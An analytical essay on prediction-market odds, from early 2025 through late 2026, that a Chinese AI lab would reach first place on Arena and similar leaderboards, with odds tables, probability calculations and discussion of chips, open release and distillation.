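A small Manifold market, *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance*, moved in the opposite direction from the headlines. It gave developers until the start of February 2025 to match o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI had announced on 20 December, on any one of six benchmarks. The price was 20% around 8 January, after V3's release. Before that release, one commenter had worked out that DeepSeek would build a reasoning model on its next base model, which would be much better than the last. DeepSeek had already shown that it could train a reasoning model, so the commenter's main doubt was whether it could finish by the end of January.

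DeepSeek finished in time, and by about 31 January the price had fallen to 2%. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against o3's 96.7%, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against o3's 87.7%. It also fell short on the two coding benchmarks, and DeepSeek published no results for the remaining two. R1 was impressive, but its release removed the possibility of an even better model arriving in January. The approaching deadline would have lowered the price in any case, and only 21 people had traded.

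The known odds from these months, in order of date, are:

| Date | Event or question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | RAND: Chinese model in the top three within 12 months | about 27% |
| Late November | RAND: same question | 24% |
| 26 December | DeepSeek releases V3 | |
| 3 January 2025 | Polymarket: any unlisted lab first on 31 January | 2% |
| About 7 January | Polymarket: any lab except the four favourites first at the end of 2025 | about 9% |
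| About 8 January | Manifold: Chinese rival to o3 by February | 20% |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | |
| 23 January | RAND: final forecast, on the day R1 ranks third | 30% |
| 27 January | Nvidia falls by almost 17% | |
| 30 January | Polymarket: DeepSeek first on 28 February | 5% |
| About 31 January | Manifold: Chinese rival to o3 by February | 2% |
| 27 February | Polymarket: DeepSeek first on 28 February | 0.2% |

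R1 showed that a Chinese lab could come within a few months of OpenAI on reasoning. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance* also shows the gap narrowing, with the American lead on Arena falling from 103 points in January 2024 to 23 in February 2025. The odds of a Chinese lab taking first place were low before R1 and low again on 30 January, ten days after its release. A brief spike in between is quite possible, but it would have mostly faded by then.

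Some play-money traders remained more hopeful. In early April, traders on Manifold's *DeepSeek will have the best language model in the world* gave DeepSeek an 11% chance of leading by a clear margin on 1 February 2026. A 90-point lead on Arena, equivalent to winning about 63% of comparisons with the runner-up, would be enough. An 11% chance seems too high for such a demanding condition, and the market had only ten traders to correct it.

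### Slower questions about mathematics and chips

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25.2% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* was a market on whether a Chinese model would beat that score by the end of 2025. Specialised mathematics models counted, and the model didn't have to be public, but Epoch AI had to verify the score independently.

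This last condition worried traders from the start. Before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, one of them doubted that Epoch AI would share its problems with Chinese companies. Another replied that a Chinese model would very probably be good enough by 2026 and that testing was the main obstacle. This trader offered to buy Yes at 46%.

After R1 came out, two traders argued about computing power. Both thought DeepSeek had roughly 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. One thought o3 had needed little more computing power than o1, so DeepSeek could match o3 within the year using the chips it had. The other guessed that OpenAI had used around 20,000 chips for a month or more, and expected American export controls to hold DeepSeek back after a delay. The first trader also offered to buy Yes at 55%. Someone would soon have accepted that offer if the market price had been far lower, so the price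 in early 2025 was probably well above the 23% of July.

By mid-December the price had fallen to 15%, so no verified score had yet settled the question. The decline may reflect both lower confidence in Chinese models' mathematical ability and doubts about whether Epoch AI would test them. When one trader brought up DeepSeek's new Math V2 model, another expected that Epoch AI wouldn't evaluate it, and that it would score badly if it did.

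Metaculus provides little evidence of R1's effect. Its questions on a Chinese frontier model and a Chinese frontier lab had resolved by mid-2024. The companion question on Chinese chips was still open, but its record is too sparse to show whether R1 changed the forecast. The community prediction of 71% dates from some time between October 2024 and March 2025, so it could come from before or after R1. It came from 27 forecasters, half of whom gave between 50% and 79%. By early September 2025 the prediction was probably near 85%, since Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025) used that value as its threshold and forecasters gave a 44% chance of exceeding it.

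Chip supply is a more likely cause of that increase than DeepSeek's success. Around the same time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99.9% chance that a Chinese firm would make a large order of domestic AI chips before 2027. V3, the base for R1, had used Nvidia hardware, so it could not have met the question's conditions.

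## The odds of 2025 and 2026 against what happened

Polymarket traders bet on whether a Chinese model would reach first place in 2025 or by June 2026, and none did by either deadline. For the end of 2026, they put the chance at 14% in late April and at roughly half that by mid-June. A Chinese model did come close in early August, when Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 13 points behind the leader on Text Arena, but by late November the gap was 39 points, the same as in March.

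### Prices since April 2025

The 2025 market had generous terms, since a tie for the highest Arena score was enough and the rules didn't specify a style-control setting. On Polymarket, 893 people traded it, and the last Yes trades were at 0.1 cents. Near the end, one trader spent about $2,060 on No at 99.9 cents for a profit of about $2.

How the price moved earlier in the year is unclear. In mid-December, Yes on Kalshi's stricter contract for 2025 cost 3 cents on Robinhood, which looks too high with two weeks left. Anyone able to buy No at 97 cents would have earned 3% in those two weeks, so 3 cents was probably the asking price for Yes rather than a price at which many people could sell.

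Traders also bet on whether individual companies would reach first place that year. Accrue shows about $610,000 of trading on DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu together, and all three contracts ended at zero. Anthropic's contract, with $603,000 of trading, also ended at zero, while xAI's paid out. A lab could evidently be at the frontier in 2025 without reaching first place under these rules.

The successor market, which ran until 30 June 2026, was at 2% on Polymarket on 18 May and 1.9% in early June. Some traders had been far more optimistic, including one account on Accrue that bought 559 Yes contracts at an average of 28 cents and lost about $156. In July, State of AI Report wrote that Chinese models had reached the top five of the overall ranking, but none had taken and held first place.

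Polymarket's contract for the end of 2026 is still open. It was priced at 14% on 29 April, when Kalshi's contract for the same year was at 16%. Polymarket's price then fell to 9% around 12 May and 8% on 18 May.

Some decline is normal for a deadline question as time runs out. To see how much, suppose the chance is the same every day. With 246 days left on 29 April, a 14% chance overall means a daily chance p for which

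(1 − p)^246 = 0.86

so p is about 0.06%. By 18 May there were 227 days left, and the remaining chance should have been

1 − 0.86^(227/246) ≈ 13%

Time alone therefore accounts for about one percentage point of the fall. The other five may have come from traders becoming more pessimistic about Chinese labs, but one or two people selling could also have caused them. Total trading in the contract had reached only $10,800 by 18 May, and the gap between the buying and selling prices was 2 cents.

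Under the same assumption, the prices of the two Polymarket contracts on 18 May were roughly consistent. An 8% chance over the 227 days to the end of the year implies a chance of about 1.6% over the 43 days to the end of June, and the June contract was priced at 2%.

Traders on Kalshi were less pessimistic. Solflare shows Kalshi's contract at 12% in early June, when the passing of time alone would have lowered it from 16% to just under 14%. A few days later, trades on Polymarket valued Yes at between 6 and 8 cents, according to Struct. The two contracts have almost the same rules, so the difference probably isn't about AI. Someone could have bought Yes on Polymarket for 7 cents and No on Kalshi for about 88, and collected $1 at the end of the year. That is a decent return on 95 cents, but fees would have taken some of it, and the market was too small for anyone to make much money. The largest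 recent sale of Yes on Polymarket brought in $121.

These were the odds at each date:

| Date | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Kalshi: Chinese model alone in first place in 2025 | 3% |
| End of December 2025 | Polymarket: Chinese model first or tied in 2025 | 0.1% |
| 29 April 2026 | Polymarket: Chinese model strictly first by the end of 2026 | 14% |
| 29 April | Kalshi: Chinese model alone in first place in 2026 | 16% |
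| About 12 May | Polymarket: by the end of 2026 | 9% |
| 18 May | Polymarket: by the end of 2026 | 8% |
| 18 May | Polymarket: first or tied by the end of June | 2% |
| Early June | Kalshi: in 2026 | 12% |
| About 12 June | Polymarket: by the end of 2026 | 6–8% |
| 13 October | Polymarket: any company except the four favourites first on 31 October | about 3% |

The last dated prices for both end-of-year contracts are from June, so they don't show how traders reacted to Kimi K3 in July. Prices may well have jumped. Fortune (2026) reports that K3 surprised people who follow the subject for a living, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

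If it did jump, related markets later showed little sign of it. In late August, a few weeks after Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, nobody was bidding for Alibaba or DeepSeek in Kalshi's market on the LiveBench coding table. 商傳媒 put Kimi K3 ninth in that table with 81.45 points, against 85.99 for Claude Fable 5. By 13 October, the prices 吳 reported for the end of that month left about 3% for every company outside the top four. The only underdog whose odds had risen was Meta, after it released its Muse Wonder models.

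If the 7% chance in mid-June were spread evenly over the rest of the year, about 1% would be left for the 26 days after 5 December. Even that may be too high, given the scores in late November.

### A small gap and several rivals

The table below compares the best American and Chinese scores on Text Arena. The first two rows come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), and the others come from IT之家's weekly digests.

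| Period | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI o1, 1405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1400 | 5 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1503 | ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1464 | 39 |
| 13–19 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1507 | Kimi K3, 1486 | 21 |
| 27 July–2 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1509 | Qwen 3.8 Max, 1496 | 13 |
| 16–22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Kimi K3, 1488 | 39 |

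The 5-point gap is from before xAI's Grok 3 took first place later that February. It also depends on style control, which Stanford HAI left on. Voronoi's figure for the same month was 23 points.

The 13-point gap in August probably understates how far Qwen trailed Fable 5. Qwen's score of 1496 came from only 3,327 votes and had a margin of error of 10 points. By late November it had more than 40,000 votes and a score of 1484, according to IT之家, while Fable 5 had fallen to 1504. If those later scores are more accurate, the real gap was about 20 points.

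Even with a true gap of 13 points, Qwen would have had a poor chance of first place, because it had to beat the best model from any American lab. Suppose each lab's best score on the deciding day varies independently around its expected value, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A Chinese lab whose expected score is 13 points below a single American rival's has an 18% chance of finishing ahead. Against four such rivals, its chance is only about 3%, since at least one will usually do better than expected.

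China also has several strong labs, which improves its chances. If four Chinese labs are each 13 points behind four American ones, the chance that one of the Chinese labs comes first is about 9%. The 10-point spread is a guess and the labs' results aren't really independent, so these numbers only illustrate how a gap that users would hardly notice can make first place unlikely.

American labs also keep releasing new models. Seven of the ten leading models in late November hadn't been in the top ten in early August, and all ten came from Google, Meta and Anthropic. Over the same period, Kimi K3 fell from 13th place to 22nd even though it gained three points, and Qwen 3.8 Max fell from 5th to 26th. If a Chinese lab aims for the current top score, the top score will therefore often have risen by the time its model is ready.

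### Has the gap closed?

Stanford HAI says the performance gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed", and that the two countries' models have traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. The second claim doesn't fit Arena's history. DeepSeek's R1 shared first place for a while in January 2025 under the old ranking system, but the lead didn't switch between the countries several times. Stanford HAI also says DeepSeek had "matched and surpassed" the top American systems by February 2025, but Stanford HAI's own scores put R1 five points behind o1.

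The outcome of Polymarket's 2025 market is further evidence against Stanford HAI's claim. A Chinese model needed only to tie for the highest Arena score once while the market was open, and none did. Stanford HAI may have meant other rankings, but it names none to support the claim, and Kimi K3's success in front-end coding came later.

Stanford HAI also expresses the 39-point gap of March 2026 as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1464. This percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the percentage to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, but the American model would still be expected to win about 56% of its comparisons with the Chinese one.

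The gap staying "in the single digits", as Stanford HAI puts it, isn't reassuring for Chinese labs. A 10% gap would be about 146 points, and the American model would then win 70% of the time.

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, reaches a very different conclusion with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In December 2025, the last month of the data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3 points, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 144.6. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had 146.8, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of these models, 154.0. Some of the margins of error are wide, especially for Qwen3-Max, so the order of the Chinese models and o3 is uncertain.

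The two organisations disagree less than it seems. Scores at the top of Text Arena rise slowly, so a few points can represent many months of work. When Kimi K3 entered in July, it was 21 points behind the leader and had the same score as Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released eight months earlier. Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in March, still had 1503 points in late November, 15 more than the best Chinese model.

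At a gap of 39 points, voters preferred the weaker model in 44 of every 100 comparisons, so "effectively closed" is a fair description for someone choosing a chatbot. Epoch AI's measure is more useful for forecasting who will be first, because a lab that is usually seven months behind has to speed up a lot, or its rivals have to slow down, before it can lead.

### Could a Chinese lab take the lead?

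The most familiar reason to doubt that a Chinese lab will lead is computing power. American export controls restrict sales of the best Nvidia chips to China, which leaves Chinese labs with less capacity for training and experiments. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, accepts that this is a significant constraint, but its *Two Loops* (2026) argues that Chinese labs can work close to the frontier anyway because they share their models and methods openly. Axios says that Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips through large smuggling networks.

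This better explains how Chinese labs keep up than how they would get ahead. The commission says Chinese labs' advances in model design and training have become industry standards, so American labs use them too, with more chips. Kimi K3 doesn't suggest that chips have become less important, either. Moonshot says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios. Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes the analyst Max Weinbach, who said that running it well takes Nvidia hardware costing $4 million to $6 million per rack. He thought K3 "doesn't really change anything" about the economics of computing.

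Others see open release as an advantage in itself. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, said K3 marked a moment when open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones, according to Fortune. On Arena's own text ranking, though, closed models have mostly extended their lead. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 7 points in August 2024 and by 49 in March 2026.

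Open release also helps competitors. Abacus.AI, an American company, adapted K3 into a model called Smaug-Agentic, which scored 82.47 in LiveBench's coding table, a point above K3.

The commission also makes a subtler argument, that open models spread quickly through factories, robots and research, and the data from this use could give China advantages that American labs can't easily copy, even if they stay ahead on benchmarks. *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) similarly contends that China has a different goal. Both arguments may be right, but neither is a reason to buy Yes on a contract about Arena. If Chinese companies care more about adoption than about first place, the odds on these contracts should be lower.

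Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is a reason to think Chinese labs depend on American ones. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of doing this through millions of exchanges. A lab that learns mainly by copying has trouble overtaking the model it copies, and it needs its rivals to release new models before it has new material to learn from.

However, a copy can be better than the original at some tasks if its developer adds enough training of its own. K3 beat Fable 5 in front-end coding, so whatever Moonshot took from Claude didn't limit K3 to Claude's level there. Some people on social media suggested instead that Moonshot had trained K3 to do well on standard tests. That fits K3's text results poorly, because its score has stayed between 1485 and 1488 through more than 44,000 votes on prompts that users wrote themselves.

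The last argument is that American labs have better models in reserve. When K3 came out, Axios pointed out that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 were on the way and could restore some of the American lead. In front-end coding, this happened very quickly. By the beginning of August, Opus 5 led K3 by 1705 points to 1676. But Axios also said China had shown it could catch up fast, whatever the Americans released next. Qwen4 Max's results partly support this. Alibaba's model entered the front-end ranking in November with 1751 points, well above Opus 5's August score, but it placed only ninth, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1824 by then.

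American labs could still lose first place on a leaderboard by holding back too many models, because unreleased models aren't ranked. Regulation could have the same effect. According to 商傳媒, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after announcing it on 9 June, and Anthropic restored it only on 1 July. But the United States had more than one model ahead of China's. Two older versions of Claude also outscored every Chinese model in early August, and by late November, 21 models from outside China ranked above Kimi K3.
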